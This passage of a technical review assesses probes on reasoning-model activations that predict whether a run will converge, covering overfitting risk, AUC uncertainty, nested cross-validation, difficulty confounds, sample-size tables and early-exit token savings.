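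The reduction should be fitted separately in each fold, using only the training runs. Fitting PCA on all the runs usually does limited damage because PCA doesn't use the labels. Using all the runs to select coordinates by their correlation with the outcome does much more damage. If someone picked the best 20 of 3,584 unrelated coordinates using all 200 runs and then cross-validated, the AUC would be about 0.9 even with random labels.

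Early stopping ends training before the probe has fitted all the noise in the data. It works because training tends to pick up the broad patterns first. The usual method is to watch the loss on validation runs. Those runs can't be used for training, and with 32 of them the loss is a very noisy guide to when to stop. Fixing the number of training steps in advance avoids both problems, but the number has to come from experience with similar data.

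Combining probe scores instead of activations limits how much the combination can overfit, but a plain average of the scores can't detect a pattern that depends on two activations together. Stacking can weight the scores better, though its extra round of cross-validation leaves even fewer runs for training each probe.

Collecting more runs is the only remedy that makes the real signal easier to find without restricting what a probe can learn, and the extra computation is not prohibitive. Oladri and colleagues drew their 200 problems from a set of 933. At their average of about 6,800 tokens per run, the remaining 733 would take roughly 5 million tokens. Adding the HARP problems that Nikankin and colleagues used would bring the total to several thousand, though many of these are easier than AIME problems.

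Sampling several runs per problem at a normal temperature also provides more data, but ten runs on one problem are less informative than one run on each of ten problems if the signal mostly reflects problem difficulty. All runs on a problem also have to stay in the same fold. Jia and Mu grouped their data by original question in this way.

### Which proposals are riskiest

With 200 runs, the sliding window is the safest of the three proposals if it averages the scores of a single linear probe. At worst, the average is likely to do slightly worse than the best checkpoint. Joining nine checkpoints into one input is riskier, but with a strong penalty it is much less risky than one would expect from its 32,257 weights. A learned recurrent network over the readings would be far riskier than either.

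A plain average over a few layers chosen in advance adds little risk of overfitting, and the results of Bakker and Louizos suggest that even a penalised linear probe on all layers would probably be harmless. Learning weights for 28 closely correlated scores is more fragile than you would expect from its 29 parameters.

Nonlinear probes are the most likely to overfit. A one-head attention probe is the more cautious option because it only doubles the number of weights, but it must learn both where to attend and how to classify from the same 160 outcomes. The MLP on one activation is more likely to reduce accuracy than to improve it. An MLP on all 28 layers would be the worst way to combine two of the proposals, since it would have more than 6 million weights and has the poorest record in the comparison above.

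With several thousand runs, the methods rank about the same by risk of overfitting, but the possible losses are small, so the likely gains matter more. Learning weights for layers or checkpoints becomes reasonable, since a few dozen numbers are easy to estimate from that much data. A single-layer MLP and an attention probe also become worth trying, and either could beat a plain average. The all-layer MLP would still have about 2,000 weights per run at 3,000 runs, more than the single-layer MLP has at 160 runs.

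## Telling a real gain from noise, and a useful gain from a small one

Any test of the three proposals would start from the AUC of 0.608 that Oladri and colleagues obtained at layer 20. That figure is less certain than it looks, and the experiment left out some of the most important comparisons. Unless a source is named, the calculations below are based on the published counts and averages and do not appear in the paper.

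### How uncertain the starting figure is

Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, gave a formula for the standard error (SE) of an AUC. They wrote it for radiologists rating scans, but it works for any scores. With n₁ converged runs, n₀ failed runs and an AUC of A,

SE² = [A(1 − A) + (n₁ − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n₀ − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (n₁n₀)

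Q₁ is the chance that two random converged runs both score higher than a random failed run. Q₂ is the chance that one random converged run scores higher than two random failed runs. The usual approximations are Q₁ = A/(2 − A) and Q₂ = 2A²/(1 + A), where A is the AUC. For 124 converged runs, 76 failed runs and an AUC of 0.608, Q₁ is 0.437, Q₂ is 0.460 and the standard error is 0.040. The 95% confidence interval is about 0.53 to 0.69.

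The formula needs only the AUC and the two counts, and it seems to lose little by ignoring the individual scores. *Confidence limits, error bars and method comparison in molecular modeling* found close agreement across forty datasets between the formula and a method that uses all the scores.

The ±0.080 that Oladri and colleagues report is instead the spread between the five folds. For a single fold of 40 runs, the formula gives a standard error of about 0.09, so sampling noise alone would explain that spread.

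Comparing two probes on the same 200 runs is more precise than comparing two separate experiments, because chance variation in which problems were sampled affects both probes. If their scores have a correlation of 0.8, the standard error of the difference between their AUCs is about 0.026. A true gain of 0.03 would then reach significance only about one time in five. The observed gain would have to exceed 0.05 to be significant, so an experiment that detected a true gain of 0.03 would exaggerate it.

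Chance performance is also above 0.5 because of the max(AUC, 1 − AUC) correction. If Oladri and colleagues applied it in each fold, 0.608 would be only 1.25 standard deviations above chance, even before allowing for the choice of layer. The published figures are not enough to tell whether they did that or corrected only the average. AUCs as low as 0.533 would be a little surprising if each fold was corrected, but the four reported spreads (0.044 to 0.080) are smaller than they should be if the folds were uncorrected.

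Their p-value of 0.063 has a different problem. It comes from a test of whether the activation probe beats the behavioural features, averaged over nine checkpoints. For single checkpoints, they ran the test on the difference in AUC in each of the five folds. If the probes were equally good, each difference could just as easily have had the opposite sign, so all 2⁵ = 32 patterns of signs would be equally likely. All five folds favour the same probe in only two of these patterns, one for each probe, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/32 = 0.0625.

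If the test for the whole sweep also worked fold by fold, 0.063 is the lowest p-value it could return. The activation probe would have won on average in all five folds, and no result could have crossed the 0.05 threshold. Running 100,000 permutations wouldn't help, because only 32 of them would be distinct. Oladri and colleagues attribute the lack of significance to the sample size, but the test itself may be the cause.

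That makes the p-value uninformative. The five folds share most of their training runs, so the five wins are not independent. The behavioural features are also a weak baseline, partly because one of the seven is the number of tokens at the checkpoint, which is the same for every run still going, so it can't distinguish between them.

### The best of many probes

Layer 20 was chosen as the best of 28 layers, and how much that choice inflates its AUC depends on how similar the layers are. If the layers contained no signal and behaved like five independent guesses, the best of them would have an average AUC of about 0.57, assuming the correction for taking the maximum was applied after averaging.

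The sweep over checkpoints is cleaner in this respect, because Oladri and colleagues picked layer 16 before they had seen the layer results.

A researcher testing the proposals might try three architectures, several sets of layers and several window lengths, then report the best probe. Suppose ten such probes were all as good as the linear probe, and their scores correlated at 0.8. On 200 runs, the best of the ten would appear to beat the linear probe by about 0.03 by chance, which is as large as most real gains one could reasonably hope for.

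Varma and Simon (2006), in *Bias in error estimation when using cross-validation for model selection*, measured this kind of bias on simulated data. Each dataset had 40 samples in two equal classes and 6,000 features unrelated to the class. They tried many settings of a classifier, kept the one with the lowest cross-validated error, and reported that error. The selected classifiers did no better than chance on new data, yet the reported error was below 30% in 18.5% of the datasets for one type of classifier and in 38% for a support vector machine with two adjustable settings.

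Nested cross-validation largely solves this problem. For the convergence data it would work as follows:

1. Set aside one outer fold of 40 runs.
2. Divide the other 160 runs into inner folds, and use these to choose the layer, the window, the architecture and the penalty.
3. Train the chosen probe on all 160 runs and score the 40 runs once.
4. Repeat for the other outer folds, making all the choices again each time.

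The choices may differ from one outer fold to the next, so the resulting AUC describes the whole procedure of choosing and training a probe rather than any one probe. In Varma and Simon's simulations, the nested estimate came very close to the performance on new data. Nesting removes most of the bias but doesn't reduce the noise, so the standard error with 200 runs would still be about 0.04.

Chiu and Liu (2026), in *Probing Functional Correctness in Diffusion Language Models*, applied this check and another to a problem much like convergence. A diffusion language model starts with a fully masked text and fills it in over many steps, instead of writing from left to right. Chiu and Liu trained linear probes on the activations of two such models to predict whether the finished output would be correct. They searched every layer and four regions of the text, more than a hundred combinations in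 all.

As a control, Chiu and Liu shuffled the labels and repeated the search. The best AUC was 0.53 to 0.58 on shuffled labels, compared with 0.65 to 0.88 on the real ones. An AUC of 0.608 would be only about 0.03 above the top of that control range, and Oladri and colleagues don't report a similar control. The two studies' results aren't directly comparable, though, because Chiu and Liu had 257 to 1,319 examples per task and searched a larger grid.

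Nested cross-validation lowered their AUCs by only 0.01 on average, but by more on the two smaller tasks, which had fewer than 300 examples. For one model on one of those tasks, the drop averaged 0.035 and reached 0.072. On the two tasks with more than 1,000 examples, no average drop exceeded 0.009. *Improving the Robustness of Variable Selection and Predictive Performance* reports the same tendency in simulations, where the overestimate was most evident with a weak signal or a small sample, and the convergence data have both.

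### Readings, runs and problems

A sliding window produces many readings per run, which can make a dataset look bigger than it is. Nine checkpoints on 200 runs give 1,800 readings but only 200 outcomes. Treating each reading as a separate case would wrongly shrink the calculated standard error from 0.040 to 0.013. Medical researchers have the same problem when a patient has several lesions. *Artificial Intelligence for Breast MRI Lesion Classification* warns that the Hanley–McNeil formula may then understate the uncertainty, because it assumes independent observations.

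The solution is to count each run once. The researcher combines each run's readings into one score, or evaluates one checkpoint at a time, and calculates uncertainty by resampling whole runs, keeping each run's readings together.

Keeping all attempts at a problem in the same fold prevents a probe from scoring well on the test set by identifying problems that usually failed in training. This also applies when pooling the two passes of greedy decoding and when making the inner folds used to choose a layer.

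### Difficulty and format

The most obvious missing baseline is the problem's number on the exam, which predicts convergence better than the activation probe does.

The published counts behind the simple rule that separates problems 11 to 15 from the rest are slightly inconsistent with the paper's accuracy percentages. No split of the other problems' 95 converged and 46 failed runs between easy and medium problems reproduces those percentages. Some runs may be missing from the breakdown. If about 16 runs on the easier problems are missing, which would fit most of the percentages, the rule's AUC rises from 0.656 to 0.67. The discrepancy doesn't affect the comparison with the probe.

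A probe could reach an AUC of 0.61 without detecting anything about the run itself. If its score had a correlation of 0.43 with the problem number, and no other connection to the outcome, its AUC would be about 0.61. The existing result is therefore compatible with a mediocre detector of problem difficulty.

In one of two tests of this possibility, Chiu and Liu gave only the prompt to a different language model, Qwen-2.5-7B, and trained a probe on its activations to predict whether the diffusion models would succeed. The probe's AUCs were between 0.67 and 0.76, close to those of probes on the diffusion models' own activations at the first step. Chiu and Liu conclude that much of the early signal is prompt difficulty that any model could detect.

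Their other test started five generations of each prompt from different random seeds. The probe scored all five near the beginning, and only the highest-scoring one ran to completion. This brought no improvement on the one task they tried. The early probe's scores separated hard prompts from easy ones, but apparently didn't separate promising attempts at the same prompt from unpromising ones.

The equivalent test for convergence needs several runs per problem, sampled with some randomness. The AUC should then use only pairs of one converged and one failed run on the same problem. A probe that detects only problem difficulty would score 0.5 on these pairs, however well it did overall.

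Larger datasets bring a related risk. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) took 250 questions from each of three datasets, one testing deductive reasoning, one inductive, and one abductive (finding the best explanation). A linear probe on Qwen3-14B identified the kind of reasoning with 100% accuracy. They then removed from the activations everything a linear model could predict from the dataset, the number of answer options and the length of the response. Accuracy fell to 33.5%, about the same as guessing.

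The method itself caused part of that fall, because each dataset supplied all the questions of one kind, so removing a dataset also removed its label. The result shows that the original 100% was weak evidence, since recognising the dataset was enough to get a perfect score. It can't show that the model has no distinct representation of deductive reasoning, so the paper's title is too strong.

A researcher studying convergence could make this mistake by adding easier problems to get more runs. Suppose they combined the 200 AIME runs with 200 runs on GSM8K, the set of school word problems, and all the GSM8K runs finished. A probe that only identified which dataset a problem came from would have an AUC of 0.81. Combining AIME with HARP, the larger contest collection on which the same model finished 78% of its runs, is safer because the dataset alone would give an AUC of about 0.56. In either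 case, the researcher should report the AUC within each dataset as well as the overall figure.

### A fair test of the three proposals

Each proposal needs an opponent that differs from it in only one respect. At token 150, the comparisons could be:

| Proposal | Probe | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Nonlinear, one activation | MLP, layer 20 | Linear probe, layer 20 |
| Nonlinear, many tokens | Attention probe, tokens 1–150 | Mean-pooled linear probe, tokens 1–150 |
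| Several layers | Average of linear scores from layers 16, 20 and 24 | Linear probe, layer 20 |
| Sliding window | Average of linear scores from tokens 135–150 | Linear probe, token 150 |

The probes being compared should all make their predictions at the same token. A probe whose window ends at token 300 should be compared with one that reads only token 300, since it might beat a probe at an earlier token just because it predicts later. The linear probes should also be tuned as carefully as the other probes, including a search for the best penalty. If an MLP beats a linear probe with an untuned penalty of C = 1.0, the MLP may only have been better regularised.

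Researchers should also compare every probe with baselines that don't use the reasoning: the problem number and exam year, a word-frequency classifier on the problem's text, and a linear probe at the end of the prompt. The exam year matters because contests change. On the 30 problems of AIME 2025, only 11 of the model's runs (36.7%) converged, compared with 62.0% on the older exams.

The number of test runs needed to tell a real gain from noise depends mainly on the size of the gain. Emir, Can and colleagues (2026) calculated sample sizes in *Sample size and power analysis for ROC AUC differences in diagnostic tests* for two medical tests applied to the same patients, where the weaker test has an AUC of 0.80. A study with continuous scores needs 909 to 2,807 patients in each class to detect a gain of 0.02 with 80% power (an 80% chance of a significant result), and 225 to 693 to detect a gain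 of 0.04. The lower numbers apply when the two tests' scores correlate at 0.8, and the higher ones when they correlate at 0.3.

An AUC near 0.61 is harder to measure than one near 0.80 because its sampling variance is about 60% higher. The next table adapts the calculation to convergence and gives the total number of test runs needed for 80% power when 38% of runs fail and the weaker probe has an AUC of 0.61.

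| True gain in AUC | Scores correlate at 0.5 | At 0.8 | At 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 6,500 | 2,700 | 1,400 |
| 0.03 | 2,900 | 1,200 | 600 |
| 0.05 | 1,000 | 430 | 220 |
| 0.10 | 260 | 110 | 55 |

These are minimum numbers for comparing two trained probes. They don't account for random variation in training, so each MLP should be trained from several random starting points. They also assume a single comparison. The earlier table has four, so keeping the overall risk of a false positive at 5% requires a stricter threshold, which raises the number of runs needed to detect a gain of 0.03 from 1,200 to about 1,700.

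HARP, with 4,886 problems, is large enough for this. Only about 22% of runs on HARP fail, and the rarer class limits the precision, so the test set needs about 2,200 problems instead of 1,700. That leaves almost 2,700 for training and choosing settings. Any problem that appears in both HARP and the AIME set should be on only one side of the split.

At this size, a fixed test set is simpler than nested cross-validation and gives an equally trustworthy estimate, provided that nobody looks at it until the probes are final. The researcher should also repeat the whole procedure, including the choice of layer, on shuffled labels a few hundred times rather than three. The share of shuffled results at least as good as the real one is then a usable p-value. Taking max(AUC, 1 − AUC) is unnecessary, because a trained probe that ranks new runs backwards has failed.

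If changes in either direction were equally likely, the net shift of 11 converged runs between the two greedy passes would be unusual unless at least 30 or so of the 200 outcomes had changed. Yuan and colleagues recommend 32-bit arithmetic for greedy decoding. They tested the distilled 7B model on 500 competition problems, and its responses differed between hardware set-ups on more than 90% of them in BF16 and on 2.2% in 32-bit. Full 32-bit inference roughly doubles memory and time, but they also offer a version that stores the weights in 16 bits and computes in 32, which needs 34% less memory.

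Greedy decoding makes failures common, so ranking probes takes fewer runs in that setting. The best probe's gain would still have to hold up under the recommended random sampling. If only 2 runs in 30 fail, as Duan and colleagues observed on AIME 2025, detecting a gain of 0.03 in four comparisons would take more than 5,000 test runs. Testing only the best probe instead of four candidates lowers that number, as does looking for a larger gain.

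### What a better AUC would save

Oladri and colleagues estimate that perfect detection at the start of generation would save about 43.5% of the computation on AIME. That figure is the share of first-pass runs that failed, but failed runs are longer than the others and used about 65% of the tokens in the first pass and 56% in the second.

A real probe also stops some runs that were going to finish. Suppose it acts at token 150, with the threshold set so that it wrongly stops 5% of converging runs. If scores follow the normal model used earlier for averaging layers, the share of failing runs it catches is

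Φ(√2 × Φ⁻¹(AUC) − 1.645)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ, and 1.645 is the number of standard deviations that leaves 5% of a normal distribution in one tail. In the second pass, the 124 converged runs averaged 4,889 tokens and the 76 failed runs used 10,000 each, about 1.37 million in total. Stopping a failing run at token 150 saves 9,850 tokens, and stopping a typical converging run saves 4,739.

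| AUC | Failing runs caught | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 (guessing) | 5% | 5% |
| 0.61 | 11% | 8% |
| 0.64 | 13% | 9% |
| 0.70 | 18% | 12% |
| 0.80 | 32% | 20% |
| 0.90 | 57% | 33% |

In every row, the probe would lower accuracy by about 2.8 percentage points, because 62.0% of runs converge, 90.3% of those are correct, and the probe stops 5% of them. The loss is slightly larger if we also count the few failing runs that contain a correct answer. Overall accuracy would fall from 58.5% to less than 56%.

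At an AUC of 0.61, the probe would stop about 14 of the 200 runs, six of which were going to converge. Stopping 5% of all runs at random would save 5% of the tokens and lose nearly the same number of converging runs, so the probe contributes only three percentage points of the 8% saving. Raising the AUC from 0.61 to 0.64 would save roughly another 1% of the tokens, and it takes more than a thousand test runs to establish a gain that small. An AUC of around 0.80 would make a clear difference, but that is far above what the evidence suggests any of the three proposals would reach on this dataset.

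The savings should also be compared with those from simpler methods. Lowering the ceiling from 10,000 tokens to about 8,600 would save the same 8% as the existing probe and lose only the converging runs that need more than 8,600 tokens. Oladri and colleagues don't publish the distribution of run lengths, but if fewer than 5% of converging runs are that long, the lower ceiling is the better choice.

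A check for repeated text is a stronger competitor, because it acts only once the failure is visible. A check that stopped every failing run at token 6,000 and never stopped a good one would save 22% of the tokens with almost no loss of accuracy, which is better than an early probe with an AUC of 0.80. Real checks are less reliable, and the savings depend on when the loops begin. But any system could run one alongside the probe, and the probe would then save only 5,850 tokens by catching a failing run at token 150, instead of 9,850.

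Early exit is even less attractive when failures are rarer. If 2 runs in 30 failed and the lengths stayed the same, a probe with an AUC of 0.80 would save about 8% of the tokens, and about half of that would come from stopping runs that were going to finish. The loss in accuracy would rise to about 4 points.

These figures rely on the normal model, which may be wrong at the extremes, where an early-exit system operates. Two probes with the same AUC can differ a lot there. One may identify a tenth of the failing runs with high confidence but give no information about the rest, while the other gives a little information about all of them. The first is much better for early exit. A study of early exit should therefore report the share of failing runs caught at a fixed rate of false stops, as well as the AUC.

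The threshold should also be set on runs that aren't used for testing. Five percent of 124 converging runs is about six runs, so a threshold set to stop 5% of them might in practice stop anywhere from 1% to 9% of converging runs. With 1,000 converging runs, the range narrows to about 3.6% to 6.4%.

The calculation also assumes that the system abandons the problem after a stop. If it instead restarts the run with different sampling settings, a false stop wastes only 150 tokens. A probe with a modest AUC might then be worth using, if a restart improves the odds. A restart may not improve them if the probe's signal mostly reflects the difficulty of the problem.
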